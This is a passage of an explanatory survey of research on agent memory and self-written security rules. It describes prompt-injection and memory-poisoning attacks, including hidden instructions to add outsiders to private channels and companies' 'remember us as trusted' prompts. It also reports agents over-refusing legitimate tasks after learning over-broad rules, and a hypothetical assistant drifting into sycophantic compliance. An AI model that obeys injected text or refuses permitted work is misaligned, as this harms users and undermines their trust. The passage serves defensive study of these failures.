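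### Learning from examples in the prompt

People also teach models by putting worked examples in the prompt. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) develops a theory of how well a model performs when those examples come from a different kind of task than the ones it trained on. The paper studies a highly simplified, one-layer language model trained to predict numbers that depend linearly on their inputs. Earlier work showed that, after ideal training, such a model combines the examples with a prior assumption about what tasks usually look like.

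The simplest case is a single unknown number that the model expects to be near zero. After *N* examples it predicts

$$\frac{N}{N+\lambda}\times \text{average of the examples}$$

where λ is the strength of the prior. SpamBayes mixes its evidence and its prior in the same way, with *s* in place of λ. Suppose there are 10 examples and something shifts all of them by 4. With λ at 10, the prediction moves by 2, and with λ at 1 it moves by 3.6. Relying more on the prior makes the model less sensitive to the examples.

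As with the spam filter, the stronger prior helps against false examples, here nearly halving the damage. But if the task really has changed by 4, the stronger prior leaves an error of 2 instead of 0.4. Zhang and colleagues present a strong prior as a source of robustness, but the shifted examples in their formal set-up describe the new task accurately. The simple case suggests that a strong prior would do harm in that set-up.

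Their main result concerns capacity, which they measure by *m*, the size of the model's attention heads (the parts that relate different pieces of the input to each other). If the tasks can shift by a distance ρ and each has *d* features, then the error is at most about

$$\text{ordinary error} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. The shift that a model can safely tolerate therefore grows with the square root of *m*, so a model with four times the capacity can tolerate twice the shift. More examples help too, by shrinking the last term. If this carried over to real models, making them larger would add robustness without making them rely more on what they already believe, and would weaken the trade-off.

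The proof supports this less than the paper's title suggests. The formula for the ideally trained model's predictions contains λ and *N* but not *m*, so it implies that large and small models would respond to examples identically. The proof accounts for capacity through a separate assumption that a model's sensitivity falls as its attention heads grow. Zhang and colleagues verified the key derivations with Lean, a proof-checking program, but this can't show that the assumption holds for real models. They also say that the link to the simple prediction formula is the main thing that may fail in real language models, which use a different, non-linear form of attention.

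To see whether the pattern appears in real models, they gave 21 models with up to 7 billion parameters a few labelled examples and swapped some of the labels. They then estimated what share of the labels could be wrong before accuracy fell below 70 per cent. With eight examples, the share rose from 44 per cent for the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model to 51 and 59 per cent for the next two sizes. With four examples, the 3-billion-parameter version did slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

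A model that stays accurate when more than half of the labels are wrong must be relying at least partly on what it learned in earlier training. A model that ignores false labels this well might also ignore true ones that contradict that training. Zhang and colleagues call something similar "pseudo-robustness" when they discuss a second task, judging whether film reviews are positive.

Larger models don't always resist persuasion better. In MED-STRESS, Qwen3-4B kept more of its right answers than Qwen3-30B. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in the older Qwen 2.5 models, where the version with 7 billion parameters resisted persuasion in 49 per cent of cases on average and the version with 72 billion in 33 per cent.

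Learning from examples may also be a different ability from accepting correction. Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights in each of two small models that supported giving in to users, and set them to zero. The models then gave in less often and accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources, but they could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples. Even a correct theory of learning from examples may therefore be little help in deciding how a model should respond when a user says it is wrong.

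## Agents that keep memories and write their own rules

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as email, files and a web browser to carry out tasks in several steps. Many agents save notes on past tasks and read them before later ones, so a false lesson that someone plants in one conversation can affect the agent's work long afterward.

### From an experience to a rule

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways agents can learn from experience: adding to the text an agent will read later (such as memories and written rules), writing skills (often pieces of code the agent can run again), and retraining the agent's weights.

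Software stores text outside the model and copies the relevant parts into its input when a new task begins, so in-context learning carries over from one session to the next. People can read a stored rule and delete it. Lin and colleagues point out that nobody can undo a change to the weights so precisely. A developer can go back to a saved copy of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but that also discards everything else the model has learned since the copy was saved.

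Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, used stored rules to protect agents. Their system, SED, learns from attacks that succeed:

1. After each task, a judge (a separate call to a language model) reads the full record of what the agent did and decides whether it was harmful. SED doesn't store harmless records.
2. Another call turns each harmful record into a general rule, which sets out when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond.
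3. SED files the rule in a tree. It merges duplicates and places general rules above the specific ones they cover.
4. When a new request arrives, SED picks up to three stored rules whose content is closest to it and adds them to the agent's instructions, along with the general rules above them.

Le and colleagues tested each part of SED against AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attacker that keeps rewording harmful requests. It succeeded on 98 per cent of requests against an unprotected DeepSeek model. Reminding the model of past attacks cut this to 42 per cent, turning those attacks into rules cut it to 28, and organising the rules in a tree cut it to 18. Much of SED's protection therefore comes from generalising from attacks.

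Continuing to learn also helped. In a test with another adaptive attacker and a different model, 23.4 per cent of attacks succeeded without SED, 13.4 per cent when SED stopped learning after the first 100 harmful requests, and 9.4 per cent when it kept learning.

### How a passing instruction can last

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's email to a stranger. The model receives the request and the page as text in the same input, and may follow both the request and the hidden instruction.

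If the agent has no memory, the attack ends with the session, but an agent with a memory might save the instruction, or a conclusion based on it, and act on it again. Memory poisoning means planting false facts or unauthorised instructions in an agent's memory this way. Lin and colleagues tested 40 planted payloads on Hermes, an open-source agent framework designed to improve itself, and all 40 persisted despite Hermes's security scanner.

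Companies have already tried this on deployed products. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts that 31 companies were using to try to change what AI assistants remember. The companies put these prompts behind links such as "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products.

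Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many assistants saved the text or changed their recommendations. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. Such text is hard to filter because a user may sincerely want an assistant to remember a trusted source, and the link makes the company's words arrive as if the user had typed them.

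### One attack that taught a defence too much

SED writes its rules from its own analysis of attacks, so an attacker can't simply dictate one. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) tested whether an attacker could get SED to write a harmful rule itself.

They used a simulated Slack workspace, where an agent reads messages, invites people and adds them to channels. The agent ran on Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, and SED's judge and rule-writer ran on a DeepSeek model. SED's own judge decided which episodes to learn from, as it would have to in real use. (SED's published code for this set of tests relies on the benchmark's answer key instead.)

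The attacker hid an instruction in material the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and the judge correctly marked the episode as harmful. The right lesson would have been to ignore requests for membership changes that appear in untrusted material. SED sometimes wrote a broader rule that treated membership changes themselves as dangerous.

Noor and Jiang then froze the memory and gave the agent five legitimate requests to add or invite people, along with four unrelated tasks. They repeated the experiment ten times. The comparison version of SED had learned from an ordinary attack but not from the membership attack.

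| | Without the planted episode | With the planted episode |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate membership tasks completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Runs with at least one such task refused | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unrelated tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

The original attack failed in all 60 trials after the poisoning, whereas it had worked in all six trials on an agent with no memory. The poisoning caused an availability failure without weakening the defence, as when correctly labelled junk mail trained SpamBayes to block good mail.

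In a second batch of ten runs, the agent completed 52 per cent of the legitimate tasks, compared with 36 per cent in the first. Planting more than one episode didn't make the rule any broader. After the agent had handled some ordinary requests, its success rate recovered to between 60 and 65 per cent, but the rule stayed in memory and still interfered with adding several people at once.

### Where the attack stops working

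SED learns only from episodes that the judge labels harmful, so this attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. Nemotron obeyed it in 15 of 16 trials across the Slack workspace and a simulated bank, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did in 13 of 16. Newer versions of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi never obeyed it in Noor and Jiang's tests, so SED had no successful attack to learn the wrong lesson from. Making the agent harder to fool therefore also protects SED from this kind of poisoning.

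Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways of corrupting SED, and all of them failed:

- They tried to get an attacker's instruction copied into a rule, but SED summarised the attack instead of repeating its text.
- They added many other memories to bury a useful rule. SED retrieves rules by relevance, so it still found the useful one.
- They added related rules in the hope that SED would combine them into an unsafe one. SED kept or strengthened the protection.
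- They put false reports of harm in the output of the agent's tools. The judge looked at what the agent had actually done, and none of ten attempts fooled it.
- They split a harmful act into steps that each looked innocent. The judge recognised the combined harm in all three cases.

These results are encouraging, but they come from few trials. An attack that failed in all ten trials could still have a true success rate of about a quarter, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

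### Over-broad rules without an attacker

SED can also learn bad rules from honest work. Noor and Jiang found that the judge sometimes marked legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague to a channel or summarising a restricted channel for someone with permission to read it. SED could then write a rule against those actions. The researchers didn't measure how often this happened.

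Le and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they gave an agent 14 rules that SED had learned from harmful tasks, then tested it on harmless ones. The agent's score fell from 66.9 to 64.7 per cent, and its refusal rate rose from zero to 5.1 per cent. When SED kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1 per cent. Some of those tasks involved steps that looked suspicious out of context, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website, and the rules SED learned from them blocked similar tasks.

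This could matter more in ordinary use than in a test full of attacks. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains a successful attack and the judge wrongly marks 1 per cent of honest tasks as harmful. In 1,000 tasks, SED would learn from one real attack and about ten false alarms, so most of its lessons would be false even though the judge was right 99 per cent of the time.

### Two ways to keep a rule narrow

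Noor and Jiang tested two remedies that act while SED is writing a rule. One pairs the attack with a matched harmless example, such as an authorised user asking to add a colleague, to show the rule-writer what the rule should still allow.

The other remedy tests each new rule before SED saves it. A language model invents eight legitimate requests of the kind the rule concerns. The test rejects the rule if it would block these requests, or if it restricts an action, such as inviting people, no matter who asked for it. SED can then try up to twice to narrow the rule so that it still catches the original attack. If both attempts fail, SED keeps the narrowest version that catches the attack.

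| Legitimate membership tasks completed | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| After poisoning, no remedy | 52% | 44% |
| With a matched harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| With a test of each new rule | 88% | 60% |
| Without poisoning | 100% | 100% |

The gpt-oss figures cover only the two tasks the model could do reliably before the attack. The hidden instruction still failed in all 60 trials with either remedy and either model, so the narrower rules didn't noticeably weaken the defence. Neither remedy was clearly better overall, but testing each rule doesn't require anyone to supply a harmless example by hand. With that remedy, requests to add several people at once also succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 with the other remedy.

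This test generates requests to suit each new rule, whereas the spam-filter defence checked each message's effect on a fixed set of old mail. The test should therefore be better at detecting damage limited to a few kinds of request. It also tries to repair a bad rule before discarding it, but it requires extra model calls for every new rule.

Even when the rule was right, the agent still sometimes refused a legitimate request that the rule explicitly allowed, apparently because the request looked so much like the attack. Reading a rule therefore isn't enough to predict how a model will apply it.

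### Why Membrane's memory mostly refused too much

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that screens requests before they reach a model. Each of the program's memories pairs a description of a type of request to block with a matched description of similar requests to allow. Without this pairing, the program refused 20.5 per cent of harmless agent tasks, up from 6.3 per cent.

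Choi and colleagues tried to poison Membrane in two ways, one meant to make it refuse harmless requests and the other to make it let harmful ones through. In the table, the poisoning rate is 20 per cent.

| How the false memories got in | Harmless requests refused (first attacker) | Harmful requests let through (second attacker) |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Through the normal learning process | 15.4% | 2.5% |
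| Written directly into memory | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Written directly, with unchecked sources given a tenth of the weight | 10.8% | 2.1% |

The second attacker achieved almost nothing. Choi and colleagues explain that Membrane's model treats memories as background information and still makes its own decision. The model presumably recognises many harmful requests without help, and a false memory doesn't easily override that judgement. Making a cautious model more cautious seems easier. Even the attacker who wanted harmful requests let through mainly caused more refusals, which rose from 5.0 to 9.2 per cent when the false memories went through the normal learning process.

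Membrane's 4.6-point rise in refusals isn't comparable to SED's fall from 50 completed tasks to 18. Noor and Jiang tested SED on the kind of task their attack targeted, while Choi and colleagues averaged Membrane's refusals over a wide range of harmless requests. SED would also have looked nearly unharmed if most of the tasks in the average had been unrelated to the attack.

Membrane also became more restrictive through ordinary learning. When Choi and colleagues let it learn from a new type of attack as examples arrived, refusals of harmless requests rose in 11 of 12 tests. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful agent tasks that got through fell from 73.9 to 34.5 per cent, while the share of harmless ones refused rose from 5.1 to 17.0 per cent. That trade-off may be worthwhile, but it disadvantages the people whose harmless requests are refused.

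### Correct lessons that mislead elsewhere

The attack on SED used a real attack as its lesson, but *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can do damage with experiences that contain nothing harmful or obviously false. The attacker is an ordinary user who cannot access the memory directly. Each planted case presents an unusual problem, a method that suits it, and a warning of disaster if the agent does anything else. When the agent reflects on these cases, it may turn the method into a general rule.

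In one example, an agent saw cases where bad weather had ruined a trip and concluded that it must check the forecast before booking any travel. It then checked the weather before booking a flight to an indoor business meeting, which wasted time and money. In a medical example, an agent learned to prefer the most dangerous possible diagnosis and chose dengue fever for a patient who had chikungunya.

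The table shows the share of questions the agents answered correctly.

| Model and subject | No memory | Learning from ordinary cases | Learning from planted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, maths | 82.6% | 91.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 84.3% | 87.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 96.0% | 98.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4, medicine | 91.7% | 93.1% | 69.4% |

These figures give a rough idea of when a memory is worth having. On maths, GPT-4o gained about 9 points from learning and lost about 42 when the lessons were planted, so the memory would raise its score on average only if the chance of poisoning were below about 17 per cent. GPT-5.4 gained less and lost more, so its threshold is about 4 per cent.

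Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they are better at drawing and following general lessons. GPT-4o was indeed easier to mislead than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is less clear because that model ran in a different agent framework and lost less accuracy in medicine than GPT-4o did.

The attack was much less effective when the planted cases were mixed with many ordinary ones, so an attacker who supplies only a small share of an agent's experience would probably do less harm. Once a rule had formed, though, it could last, and the attack on tool use still succeeded 72 per cent of the time after 50 further harmless requests.

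Checking the cases for falsehood or harm helped only a little. A language model acting as an auditor cut the attack's success rate on maths from 59 to 40 per cent, but cut those of four older attacks to below 15 per cent. Looking for a wider range of cases before adopting a rule cut the rate on maths to 37 per cent, and having several agents debate the rule cut it to 29. These two defences do better because they examine whether the lesson applies elsewhere, which is where the error lies. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, similarly concludes that a legitimate experience can become unsafe when an agent reuses it outside the conditions in which it was valid.

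### Tests that go out of date

Learning after release also creates a problem for safety testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that testers normally examine a model with fixed weights, and users then get the same model. If the weights keep changing in use, the test results gradually stop describing the model people are using.

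This can happen without an attack. The Oxford article describes a hypothetical programming assistant, CodeBot, that updates its weights according to how satisfied its users are. Some users who argue with its refusals have good reasons, such as testing their own company's security. CodeBot learns that giving in usually pleases people, and over thousands of conversations it becomes less willing to refuse. Tests before release would not have shown this change. More thorough testing may not help, because *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that questioning a model can't guarantee its behaviour after even one more update.

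The Oxford article treats memory separately because stored text is easier to remove than a change to the weights. But an attack on memory can still make earlier tests invalid. The attack on SED didn't change Nemotron's weights, yet a test run the day before would have shown the model completing every membership request.

The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* explains why testers can't easily predict how memory will affect an agent's behavior. They could give an agent a large artificial memory before release, but it would be hard to imitate months of connected events in which each decision affected what the agent saw next. Learning during use could also undo earlier precautions. For instance, leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining would protect less if an agent could learn it later. A malicious user could present the material one piece at a time,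 which is harder to detect than a whole dataset submitted for fine-tuning.

The law has a similar difficulty. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that some rules, including parts of the EU's AI Act, apply to models according to the computing power used to train them, which is a weaker guide to what a model can do if it gains abilities afterwards. If each user's copy learns separately, there could be at least as many models as users. It would also be harder to decide who is responsible for harm. Suppose an insurance agent's everyday use of a model gradually teaches it to discriminate illegally. The insurance agent caused the change, but the developer is far better able to understand and prevent it.

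These arguments mostly describe a future problem for models that learn by changing their weights. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no AI company had released a general-purpose model that kept learning from everyday use, although the programming company Cursor was updating a specialised model several times a day. Agents with written memories already exist, so the problem applies to them now.

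### What the replies cost

Giving each user's agent its own memory limits how far a bad lesson can spread, but it also keeps useful lessons from spreading. If 1,000 customers' agents shared a memory and faced the same new attack, one agent's failure could produce a rule that protects the other 999. With separate memories, each agent might have to fail once before it learned.

The loss may be modest where attacks are common, because the first few lessons help the most. On a score that combines blocking harmful requests with allowing harmless ones, Membrane gained about 33 points from 80 pairs of examples, and about 20 of those points came from the first seven pairs. But a typical user may never meet seven attacks. A company could compromise by sharing only rules that have passed a test on legitimate requests.

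**Source labels.** A system can record where each memory came from and give less weight to unchecked sources. In Membrane's test, this kept all the false memories written directly into the store from coming up. A true warning from an unchecked source would presumably have disappeared too, just as taking a median discards a lone correct report.

Labels are also easy to lose. The harmful rule in SED came from SED itself, which a system would normally treat as a trusted source. Wang and colleagues argue that agents tend to examine their own conclusions less strictly than outside text. A label would therefore have to pass from the original experience to every rule derived from it, and the agent would then trust many of its own lessons less.

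Users of most major assistants can look at stored memories and delete suspicious ones, as Microsoft recommends. Deleting an entry is enough if the bad lesson is stored only there. If the agent has already used it to write rules or skills, those may remain after the entry is deleted, and Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair them. Rolling the whole memory back to an earlier date is more reliable if someone knows when the trouble began, but the agent then loses every good lesson it has learned since.

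The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may drift from the version that passed its tests, logging what it learns, and replacing one-off approval with continuous certification. Frequent testing is expensive, and the system may learn from the tests and get better at passing them. Testers can avoid the second problem by switching off learning during a test, as Noor and Jiang did. Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring each user's copy could also threaten privacy, because what the copy has learned may reveal a lot about the user.

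Written memories make such monitoring easier because a monitor can read what an agent has retained as well as what it is doing now. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists this as a benefit of learning agents. For agents whose weights change, the essay says companies may keep the learning version in-house and periodically release a tested snapshot. Each snapshot would be a fixed model, so users would get new lessons only as fast as the company could test them.
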